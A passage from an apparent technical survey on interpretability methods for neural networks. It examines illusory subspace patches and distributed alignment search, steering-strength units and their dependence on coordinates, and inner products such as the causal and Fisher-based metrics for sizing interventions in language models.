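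Even so, the experiment with facts may explain why editing an MLP layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store, as other researchers had found. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction of an MLP has the same effect at the patched token as a simple edit of the MLP's output weights. An edit can therefore succeed by using a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

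### Checking the test on the toy network

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects directions it should accept. The test removes the part of a direction that the readout ignores and patches along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is suspect. They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides regard as a good description. The readout (0, 2, 1) ignores every direction at right angles to it, so removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

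But this figure comes from using a vector of the wrong length. The formula for patching along a single direction multiplies by the vector twice, once to measure the difference between the states and once to add the change, so it is a projection only if the vector has length 1. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.447, which multiplies the result by 0.447² = 0.2. Makelov and colleagues specify patching the subspace that the vector spans, which requires a unit vector, here about (0, 0.894, 0.447). The states differ by 1.79 along this vector, and the output rises by 2.24 for each unit of movement, so patching has the full effect of 4. According to a footnote in the reply, using unit vectors would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss.

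The third unit therefore passes the test, but so does the illusory direction. Removing the ignored part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), as it did for the third unit. The output is a single number, so the readout depends on only one direction, and every vector that affects the output reduces to that direction. Patching along it always has the same effect as patching the whole layer, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in the example that introduced it. With vectors of the wrong length, the illusory direction would even do better, keeping 40% of its effect against 20% for the third unit. In GPT-2's MLP, 768 directions reach the output, so the test can distinguish directions, and the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is informative.

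The test also depends on the coordinates, because it keeps the part at right angles to the set of ignored directions, and re-coding can change which directions are at right angles. The ignored directions themselves remain ignored after re-coding. Suppose a network outputs the sum of two hidden values, so its readout is (1, 1) and it ignores the direction (1, −1). The part at right angles lies along (1, 1). If we stretch the first coordinate by 3, the readout becomes (1/3, 1) and the same ignored direction becomes (3, −1). The direction at right angles to it is now (1, 3), which is (1/3, 3) in the original coordinates and points almost along the second axis.

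This doesn't undermine the GPT-2 results, because GPT-2's neurons use a smooth variant of ReLU, so their weights can't be rescaled without changing what the network computes. But in a network with ReLU or gated neurons, two copies that compute the same function could give different results on this test.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In both sites of the GPT-2 experiment, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when this happens in general. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output. To first order, patching along a unit direction d changes the output by

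(w·d)(d·Δ)

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to movement along d, and the second is how far the patch moves the state along d. Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these products add up to w·Δ, the first-order effect of patching the whole site. Patching a subspace can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole site only if patching the remaining directions would move the output back. In the toy network, the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 and the third unit have effects of 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the whole layer's effect of 4.

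For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect of any one direction is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the two vectors. The direction that achieves this lies halfway between w and Δ. If the whole-site effect is positive and θ is the angle between w and Δ, the maximum is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-site effect. The two are equal only when w and Δ point the same way. In the toy network the angle is about 72°, so the best direction has 2.08 times the effect of the whole layer. With many pairs, Tanyel and Ayvaz average the matrix wΔᵀ over the pairs and make it symmetric, taking each gradient halfway between the base and source states. To first order, the largest average effect of any one direction is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. It can lie below the average whole-site effect if different pairs need different directions.

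On this account, the network and the inputs determine the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction's effect falls. The usual objective for DAS is cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for the source run's answer. Until that probability is close to 1, a larger effect always improves the score, even when it already exceeds any effect the network produces without intervention. A squared-error objective rewards only closeness to a target value. Some other methods, such as taking the difference between two classes' average states, find a direction without measuring the effect of a patch.

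### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the final normalization, where patching the whole site has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, which they call the total effect. In 1,124 combinations of task and model, at least one direction had a larger effect than the total effect. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of them, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.

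They then trained DAS from the same starting directions, using a squared-error loss with the total effect as its target. The effects of the learned directions differed from the total by a median of 3.0%. Since the model, the data and the starting points were the same, this is strong evidence that the excess came from the original training objective.

Most of the change in the state was irrelevant to the output. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change and the readout direction was 79.7°. At that angle, by the formula above, a direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state. The angle was measured on the training pairs before any direction was trained. In every model except Gemma-2-9B, it predicted the largest effect on the test pairs with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%.

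Tanyel and Ayvaz considered whether a second feature might explain why DAS exceeded the total effect. Some of the original sentence pairs changed both the noun and whether it was singular or plural. If changing the noun pushed the output in the opposite direction, it would lower the total effect and make DAS look too strong. On new pairs that differed only in whether the noun was singular or plural, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of task and model.

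Testing on new inputs of the same kind doesn't remove the excess either. On held-out prompts about cities, objects and other entities, DAS exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where it was possible for a direction to do so. A direction that pushes every input too far in the same way will also push new inputs too far. When the test sentences had a different construction or template from the training sentences, the excess often disappeared, but mostly because no direction exceeded the total effect then.

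Inside the network, whole-site patching at one position usually produces only part of the total effect, because other positions still carry information from the base run. One example uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and a movie review whose verb is either "cherished" or "hated". Copying the verb's whole state at layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while patching only the direction learned by DAS produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention weights at their base values, the DAS patch lost 89% of its effect. The learned direction worked mainly by making the last word attend more to the verb, which copying the whole state does not do.

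Across six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-site patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-site patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. They resemble the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues warn about.

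The squared-error target also has to suit the location. Inside the network, DAS trained toward the total effect still exceeded whole-site patching by a median of 0.09 times the total effect, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy. Using each location's own whole-site effect as the target removed most of the excess.

But a matching effect doesn't show that the search has found the right direction. In the original toy network, the illusory direction has the same effect as the whole layer, so it and the third unit would score equally in a search for directions that match the whole-layer effect. Changing the objective corrects the size of the effect but doesn't determine which of many directions holds the variable.

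### Rankings of methods

This affects benchmarks that rank methods by how strongly their interventions change the output. One such benchmark, CausalGym, compares seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks. In its published results, the median score of DAS is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-site patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 of the tasks. After they corrected the swap, simple probes and differences of means scored close to whole-site patching on those tasks. DAS still scored higher than every other method on all 19, at each of the five model sizes they reran.

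They also rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and compared DAS with whole-site patching at the locations where DAS did best. Almost all of DAS's lead remained when both methods were applied at the same location, so DAS hadn't found a better place in the network. CausalGym itself reports a second score, which subtracts a method's result on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that score, DAS was no better than whole-site patching on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes. Not every published finding changes, since a path through the network that CausalGym had inferred from DAS also appeared where whole-site patching had its largest effects.

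Another published result looks weaker after the comparison. In 2024, Tigges and others reported that a single direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% when patched at every position of a layer, on a scale where whole-site patching scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0 to 137.4%. The range includes 100%, so this result doesn't reliably exceed the whole-site effect.

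*MIB* also ranks DAS as the best method for locating an algorithm's variables, and finds the features of sparse autoencoders no better than neurons. It mostly scores methods by accuracy, which can hide an excess over the total effect. Once whole-site patching gets every test pair right, a stronger patch can't improve the score. Before that point, the excess may raise accuracy. In about half of the cases where DAS exceeded the total effect at the last state, it also had significantly higher accuracy than whole-site patching.

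But a learned subspace can outperform copying the whole state without inflating the effect. Some test pairs in *MIB* and *RAVEL* require an intervention to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and leave the others alone. Copying the whole state changes them all, so it should fail on these pairs. A subspace that succeeds has separated the attributes to some extent, and the size of the whole-state effect doesn't measure that ability. Comparing the two effects is most useful when a method scores higher for having a larger effect on the same output.

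Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting a learned effect:

1. *Measure whole-site patching at the same location.* Use the larger of two values, its effect alone or the effect it adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence.
2. *Report the ratio of the learned effect to this value.* If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected.
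3. *Look for locations where only the learned patch works.* If whole-site patching has no reliable positive effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. All this takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients, so there is little reason to leave it out. The learned residual direction in GPT-2 would get a ratio of about 1.14, but that doesn't make the direction wrong. Makelov and colleagues presented it as a success and had other evidence for it, including that the heads known to write the name position write to it.

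### How the excess depends on coordinates

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example in which the state changes by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the best single direction, which lies 22.5° from the first axis, has an effect of 1.207, but it also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input doesn't change. Patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, and the two effects add up to 1.

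The original calculation uses one set of coordinates throughout, and the rest of this paragraph extends it to others. A linear change of coordinates multiplies Δ by a matrix and the gradient w by the inverse transpose of that matrix, so w·Δ stays the same. The formula for the best direction also contains the lengths of w and Δ, which can change.

Suppose we replace (h₁, h₂) with (h₁ + h₂, h₂). The change in the state is still (1, 0), but the gradient becomes (1, 0), because the sum that affects the output is now the first coordinate. The two vectors point the same way, so the best direction has an effect of 1 and there is no excess. If we instead divide h₂ by 10, the change in the state is still (1, 0), but the gradient becomes (1, 10), and the best direction has an effect of ½(1 + √101), or about 5.52.

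| Coordinates | Change in state | Gradient | Whole state | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (h₁, h₂) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.207 |
| (h₁ + h₂, h₂) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (h₁, h₂/10) | (1, 0) | (1, 10) | 1 | 5.52 |

We can get the same numbers without changing the coordinates, by changing the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and right angles. A symmetric matrix S with positive eigenvalues defines the inner product of a and b as aᵀSb, and the ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix. A projection that is orthogonal under S then has a largest possible effect of

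½(wᵀΔ + √(wᵀS⁻¹w × ΔᵀSΔ))

The second line of the table uses the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Both terms under the square root are 1, so the best effect is 1. The third line uses the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01, which makes the terms 101 and 1, and the best effect is again about 5.52. The whole-site effect wᵀΔ doesn't depend on S.

If the whole-site effect of a pair is positive, some inner products remove the excess and others make it as large as we like. If the whole-site effect is zero but w and Δ are both nonzero, no inner product removes the learned effect entirely, though some make it as small as we like. The network therefore determines the range of effects only after we have chosen an inner product.

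How much this matters depends on the site. Tanyel and Ayvaz took their measurements in the residual stream. With RMSNorm or LayerNorm, the permitted changes there preserve lengths and angles, so the excess and the median angle of 79.7° are the same in every equivalent copy of the model. After the final normalization, however, the last hidden state can be transformed by any invertible matrix, so the excess for a given pair could be zero in one equivalent copy and huge in another. An attention head's values can also be transformed by any invertible matrix.

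Including oblique projections in the search would avoid having to choose which directions count as perpendicular, but it would make the problem worse. In the two-dimensional example, an oblique patch can measure the difference in the first coordinate and add it along (1, t) for any number t, so its effect, 1 + t, has no upper limit. The largest possible effect is then the same in all coordinates, but only because it is infinite, and a search whose objective always increases with the effect would never settle on a direction.

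## Whether the size of an intervention means the same in all coordinates

Some interventions add to a state or rescale it instead of copying values from another run, so the researcher has to decide how large they should be. The best known is steering, which adds a vector v to the state to push a model toward some behavior:

h_new = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. If it is too small, the behavior doesn't appear, and if it is too large, the model's performance collapses (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*). A strength that works in one copy of a network can be too small or too large in another copy that computes the same function.

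### Differences of means and unit vectors

Suppose a site holds two numbers and the network outputs their sum, so its readout is (1, 1). A common way to get a steering vector is to average the states over prompts that show a behavior and subtract the average over prompts that don't. If this difference of means is (4, 0), adding it to the state raises the output by 4.

If we double the first coordinate and halve its readout weight, the readout becomes (1/2, 1) and the difference of means becomes (8, 0). Adding this difference still raises the output by 4. In general, an affine map h′ = Ah + c turns the difference v into Av, so the steered state becomes A(h + αv) + c, which is the old steered state in the new coordinates. Adding α times the difference of means therefore has the same effect after any invertible affine change of coordinates.

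"Add four units along the unit vector in that direction" has different effects in the two versions. The unit vector is (1, 0) in both, but moving four units along it raises the output by 4 in the first and by 2 in the second. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that only maps that preserve lengths preserve the magnitude of an intervention. They also note that published methods use incompatible conventions. Contrastive Activation Addition gives the vectors for different behaviors equal lengths, while Activation Addition keeps the original length of the difference, so a coefficient of 4 means different things in the two methods.

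A sparse autoencoder describes a state as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by an activation. Clamping sets one of these activations to a chosen value. If the feature vector (1, 0) has activation 2, clamping it to 6 adds (4, 0) and raises the output by 4. After the first coordinate doubles, the feature vector is (2, 0), its activation is still 2, and clamping it to 6 still raises the output by 4. But if the autoencoder keeps its feature vectors at length 1, the vector is (1, 0), the activation is 4, and clamping it to 6 raises the output by only 1. Stating the target as three times the feature's usual activation removes this dependence on the coordinate's scale.

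*Scaling.* Multiplying a state by a factor commutes with every linear map but not with shifts. If a site's state h is 2, tripling it adds 4. A copy of the network that stores h + 4 holds 6 at that site, and tripling that gives 18. The later layers subtract the 4 to get 14, an increase of 12. Zero ablation multiplies the state by 0, so it also depends on the origin. The size of the factor can also fail to reflect the size of the effect. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method that multiplies attention keys by a factor. As the factor grew, the shift in the model's states leveled off almost immediately, so the method adjusts its strength by changing how many layers it steers.

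### Probe weights and gradients as directions

Researchers also steer with the weights of a linear probe, or with the gradient of some output. Both have as many entries as the state, so code can add either one to it. In the example, the gradient of the output is the readout. In the original coordinates the readout is (1, 1), and adding it to the state raises the output by 1 + 1 = 2. After the change of coordinates the readout is (1/2, 1), and adding that raises the output by 1/4 + 1 = 1.25.

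This happens because, as in attribution patching, a change of coordinates A turns a difference v between two states into Av, but a readout w into A⁻ᵀw. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe's weights to a state a "basic type mismatch".

No formula can fix this without further information. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns readouts into vectors consistently under every invertible linear map is the one that always returns zero. To see why in a small case, suppose a rule turns the readout (1, 0), which reads h₁, into the vector (p, q).

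1. Replacing h₂ with h₂ + h₁ doesn't change this readout, so the rule must still return (p, q). But the change of coordinates turns that vector into (p, q + p), so p = 0.
2. Doubling h₂ doesn't change the readout either, but it turns (0, q) into (0, 2q), so q = 0.

The missing information is an inner product, given by a symmetric matrix S with positive eigenvalues. We used such a matrix to define right angles when discussing learned subspaces, and it also converts the readout w into the vector S⁻¹w. Using the raw weights as the vector means choosing the identity matrix for S. If we convert S to the new coordinates along with everything else, the identity becomes the diagonal matrix with entries 1/4 and 1, and the vector becomes (2, 1). Adding this vector raises the output by 2, as before.

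In a residual stream with RMSNorm, rotations preserve the ordinary dot product, so using it to convert a given probe into a steering direction gives the same direction in every rotated copy of a model. That makes the direction reproducible, but it doesn't show that the dot product is a good choice.

### Absolute scale in the residual stream

Besides rotations, RMSNorm allows a uniform change of scale. If we multiply the starting vectors and every matrix that writes to the stream by 10, all the states become ten times longer. RMSNorm removes this factor, so each block reads almost exactly the same values as before. The tiny difference arises because RMSNorm adds a small constant before taking the square root, as the formula in *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (2025) shows. A steering vector of length 8 is a tenth as long as a state of length 80 in the original model, but only a hundredth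 as long as the corresponding state in the rescaled copy.

Engineers use this freedom. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dividing the stream by the square root of the number of sublayers that have written to it, which keeps its size steady and barely affects what the sublayers read. After 64 sublayers, the stream's states are an eighth as long as they would be without the division, so a vector of fixed length is eight times as large relative to them.

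In most models, the stream's norm grows with depth instead. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives that if each layer adds an independent vector of norm 1, the norm after L layers is about √L. The norm grows faster when the added vectors point in a similar direction to the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design that prevents this growth.

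The next block is sensitive to the length of the added vector relative to that of the state. Adding (0, 5) to the state (5, 0) turns it by 45 degrees, while adding it to (50, 0) turns it by less than 6. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the state's current length and tries values from 0 to 1. Rotating the coordinates or scaling them uniformly leaves this fraction unchanged. But later layers can respond very differently to two vectors of equal relative length, so the paper goes too far in describing the fraction as having the same meaning at every layer and in every model.

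*Look Before You Steer* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In a model with 2 billion parameters, steering with autoencoder features at layer 24 made the text incoherent. The paper attributes this to the norm of the residual stream, which was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficients produced a step about 2.5 times as large. But if the step grows in proportion to the norm, it is the same fraction of the state at both layers. Layer 24 is probably more sensitive for some other reason, such as its closeness to the output.

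Normalization also limits what a very large α can do. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the steered state points more and more along v, and the logits approach those that v alone would produce, whatever the prompt. In experiments on eleven language models, the loss on ordinary text rose at first and then leveled off, as predicted. At moderate α, the probability of a single token often rose, peaked and fell, because tokens that v promotes more strongly overtook it. Doubling α can therefore reverse an effect, even when v is a difference of means.

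### Noise levels and random baselines

Gaussian-noise patching adds random noise to a prompt's starting vectors to disrupt the answer, then restores clean values at one site to see whether the answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this method is highly sensitive to the noise level. With slightly less noise than in the original experiment, the model can still give the right answer.

Changing the coordinates can have a similar effect to changing the noise level. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both coordinates of the example, the output has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If we first double the first coordinate and halve its readout weight, the same noise gives the output a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12.

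A related problem affects the usual control for steering, which compares a vector with random vectors of the same length. To first order, v changes the output by w·v, where w is the gradient. Random vectors of length |v| in d dimensions have a typical (root-mean-square) effect of |v||w|/√d. The ratio of the two is

√d × cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and w. The control therefore measures a cosine similarity and inherits its dependence on coordinates. In the example, the difference of means (4, 0) has exactly the typical effect of a random vector of its length. After the change of coordinates its effect is still 4, but the typical random vector now has an effect of 6.3, so the same steering vector looks worse than chance.

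Rotating or uniformly scaling a residual stream does not change this ratio, but the control there can be too easy to beat. With 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of only 0.1 gives a ratio of 6.4. Differences between the states of unrelated real prompts are a harder control to beat.

The scale of a random vector also matters in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026). Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behavior can't single out one steering vector v. If the later layers don't respond to a direction, we can add any amount of it to v without changing the output, at least to first order. This argument is sound in any coordinates, provided the later layers don't respond to the direction on any prompt.

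To test it, they computed differences of means for five traits, such as politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to each one and scored the text with classifiers. The scores differed on average by 0.119 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

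This is weak evidence that the models ignore most directions. The steering vector, a difference of means, keeps its natural length, but the perturbation always has length 1. In a copy of either model with its stream scaled up by 10, the steering vector would be ten times longer, so the perturbation would be ten times smaller relative to it and the test would be easier to pass. The later layers also don't necessarily ignore a random direction at right angles to v.

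They also compared each difference of means with the direction in which the states varied most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two vectors' effects differed little, with Cohen's d below 0.27. They take this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. But the sign of a direction of greatest variance is arbitrary, and reversing a vector with a substantial effect should change the result. The differences would also be small if neither vector had much effect at the strength used.

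### Sizes based on real states

The simplest way to avoid arbitrary units is to use the average difference in the state between two sets of real prompts as the unit. A strength of 1 then moves the state as far as that difference. This unit still works after every affine change of coordinates, but it depends on the prompts and includes everything else that differs between the two sets.

Another option is to measure the step by how much it changes a readout. Suppose the readout in the example has a standard deviation of 2 over ordinary inputs. Adding the difference of means raises it by 4, or two standard deviations, in both versions of the network. This requires keeping the vector and the readout separate. Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making answers more truthful, instead takes a unit vector and scales it by the standard deviation of the states along that vector. Yao and colleagues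 show that the resulting step has the same effect under rotations and uniform scaling, which is enough for an RMSNorm stream. Stretching one coordinate does change the effect, because measuring the states along a vector again uses the dot product.

A third measure uses the covariance matrix Σ of the states. Under the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), a step δ of a given length is larger in directions where the states vary less. A change of coordinates turns Σ into AΣAᵀ and δ into Aδ, so the factors of A cancel and the distance stays the same. Noise with a covariance proportional to Σ does not depend on the coordinates either, and random control vectors can be drawn in the same way.

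The covariance also turns a readout w into a vector, Σw. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a probe for two groups, uses the weights Σ⁻¹v, where v is the difference between the groups' means and Σ is the covariance within the groups. Multiplying these weights by Σ gives back v.

Estimating the covariance requires many inputs, and the estimate depends on which inputs are used, as with a subspace interchange whose reference comes from the data. When there is too little data, the usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance, but this makes the measured size depend on the coordinates again.

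### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) use the unembedding vectors, the rows of the unembedding matrix, to choose an inner product. They point out that training on the output probabilities alone can't determine which inner product is right, because the final layer can be re-coded without changing those probabilities.

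They instead require concepts that can vary independently to have perpendicular directions. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of two languages and two genders, so language and gender are "causally separable". Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not causally separable, because you can't apply both changes to a word independently. A causal inner product makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

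To find one, they assume that a word picked at random from the vocabulary gives no information about one such concept through another. Knowing that the word is French, for example, shouldn't help us guess whether it refers to a man. With one further choice, this leads to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where u and v are differences between unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", and C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary.

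To see that this is invariant, replace every unembedding vector γ with Bγ + b, where B is an invertible matrix:

1. The differences u and v become Bu and Bv, since b cancels.
2. The covariance C becomes BCBᵀ, whose inverse is B⁻ᵀC⁻¹B⁻¹.
3. The new inner product is uᵀBᵀB⁻ᵀC⁻¹B⁻¹Bv, which equals uᵀC⁻¹v.

The vector C⁻¹u also transforms like a hidden state, so it can serve as a steering vector. If C is the identity in the running example, the readout (1, 1) gives the vector (1, 1), with an effect of 2. After the change of coordinates, C has diagonal entries 1/4 and 1. The readout (1/2, 1) then gives the vector (2, 1), and the effect is still 2.

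"Causal" here refers to concepts that can vary separately, not to an intervention on the network. Computing C requires only the unembedding matrix, but an experiment is needed to find out whether C⁻¹u changes one concept and leaves the others alone.

The definition doesn't determine a unique inner product either. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, requiring perpendicular directions leaves 4,096 numbers free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing them. They also chose to count every word in the vocabulary equally.

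Critics doubt that the resulting right angles reveal much about concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't appear. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. This weakens the evidence for the inner product but doesn't affect the proof of its invariance.

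One can also defend the ordinary dot product. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent tends to store independent concepts almost at right angles to each other, even though the training objective doesn't require it. If so, angles measured with the ordinary dot product contain information about how training shaped a particular set of weights, though not about the function those weights compute.

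### Sizes based on the outputs

In later work on softmax, Park and colleagues criticize the causal inner product for controlling differences between logits rather than the probabilities that matter. A step that raises other logits can change the probabilities of both "king" and "King" without changing the difference between their logits.

The alternative is to measure a step by how much it changes the model's output distribution, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. Like a patching result, this divergence stays the same under every invertible re-coding if the new experiment inserts the re-coded state.

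For small steps at the last hidden state, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that the divergence is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and a step raises one logit by 0.4. The variance is 0.04, so the formula gives 0.02, close to the exact value of 0.0199. For a rise of 4, the formula gives 2, but the exact value is 1.33. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem about the initial rise in a steered model's loss contains the same quantity, a variance of changes in log-probability multiplied by α²/2.

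To apply the idea at earlier layers, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, pull this measure back through the network. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the last hidden state with respect to the steered state, and let H be the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. A small step δ then produces a divergence of about

½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

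The matrix G measures the size of a step and also turns a gradient q into a direction, G⁻¹q. At the last layer, where J is the identity, this formula is the same as the causal inner product's, except that it weights the vocabulary differently.

| Way to state the size | Changes of coordinates it survives | What the researcher still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the added vector | Rotations and reflections | The unit of length |
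| Fraction of the state's length | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | Nothing further |
| Multiple of a difference of means | Any affine map | Two sets of inputs |
| Standard deviations of a readout | Any affine map | A readout and a set of inputs |
| Distance scaled by the states' covariance | Any affine map | A set of inputs |
| Length under G | Any affine map | The prompt at which to compute G |
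| Measured change in the output distribution | Any invertible map | The prompts and the measure of change |

The ordinary length of a step is a poor guide to its effect. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that the ratio of G's largest to its smallest eigenvalue was around 10⁷. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared predicted with measured divergences for small steps in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. In another test, Picozzi switched off autoencoder features 303 times in Pythia-410M. The predicted divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the effects, compared with 0.896 for how strongly each feature was active.

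Wang and colleagues also tested whether the metric improves steering. They pushed three language models toward different verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run", until the probability of the new form reached a set level. They then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated words had changed. Because all methods had to reach the same level, differences in the meaning of α couldn't affect the comparison. Five existing methods disturbed the other words 1.4 to 6.5 times as much as steering with the metric did in GPT-2 Small, by the median, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as much at the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters. Replacing G alone with the identity made the disturbance 1.3 to 2.5 times as large. This second comparison isolates the metric's effect, and it suggests that much of the advantage over the weaker methods came from something other than the metric. At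 the deepest layers of the larger models, the metric made no significant difference.

In practice, G has many directions with almost no effect, so computing G⁻¹q requires adding a small damping matrix. Picozzi found that transforming the damping matrix along with the coordinates reproduced the same direction to within 10⁻¹², while resetting it to the identity after the change altered the direction substantially. Wang and colleagues use the identity, multiplied by a factor that adapts to the scale of G. This preserves the direction under rotations and uniform scaling, so it suits the residual stream, but not sites that allow more general changes of coordinates.

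Some methods avoid the approximation by measuring the outputs during generation. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares several rules for setting steering strength during generation. Dynamic Activation Composition runs the model with and without a trial step at each token, and steers weakly if the next-token distributions are similar. Another rule steers more strongly when a probe's score is low. Affine changes of coordinates leave that score unchanged if the probe is converted too. A third rule sets the strength to target a fixed cosine similarity between the state and the steering vector. In general, only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve that similarity.

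When the size of a step is measured by the divergence it causes in the model's output, a step counts as small whenever the later layers don't respond to it on the prompts tested. Such a step may still move the state far from those that real inputs produce, so the divergence is a poor measure of that distance, though it is a good measure of how much the step disturbs the model's predictions. Two steps with the same divergence can also change the probabilities of different words.

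## What follows when a patch creates a state no input produces

Suppose a network's hidden state for an input number x is (x, x²). The input 1 gives (1, 1) and the input 3 gives (3, 9). Patching only the first coordinate from the run on 3 into the run on 1 gives (3, 1). Both numbers come from real runs, but no input produces them together. The later layers still compute an output from this state, and researchers disagree about whether that output is evidence about how the network handles real inputs.

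### Real parts in combinations that never occur

Whole-site patching can create such combinations too. In the factual-recall example, suppose we copy the state at the last token of "The Louvre is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in". A real prompt produced the copied state, but the later layers can still use the states at the other positions, which come from the Colosseum prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that with ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely never give a transformer exactly the same last-token state. A state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so in principle it identifies all of them. So no prompt produces the Louvre state at the last position and the Colosseum states before it.

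We can avoid creating such a state by patching a complete layer at all positions. But the patch then only reproduces the source run's output, as it does at the final hidden state, because nothing from the base run is left to combine with it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) makes the related point that one can view the whole residual vector as a bottleneck that collects all of a layer's information, but that units this coarse are hard to interpret.

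Steering can also create states that no prompt produces. All possible prompts could be listed, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a random vector or a difference of means to one of these points has probability zero of reaching another. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token position almost surely fails to produce a match at the next. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they don't cover models that round numbers.

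Almost every informative patch of a language model is therefore off-distribution in the literal sense. To identify the patches we should distrust, we would need to measure how far the states they create are from the states that real inputs produce, and that distance depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Reachable, probable and nearby states

A state is reachable if some input produces it. If an input produces h in the original network, it produces φ(h) in the re-coded one. Because φ never maps two states to the same one, h is reachable exactly when φ(h) is. This holds for any invertible φ, and also for combinations of states at several sites. So whether a patch creates an unreachable state doesn't depend on the coordinates, as long as we translate the patch along with the network.

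Whether any input can produce a patched state depends on what counts as an input. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a block that normalizes its input and adds its output back to the residual stream can produce any state if its input can be any vector. Someone who can feed a model arbitrary vectors instead of tokens can therefore produce states that no text produces.

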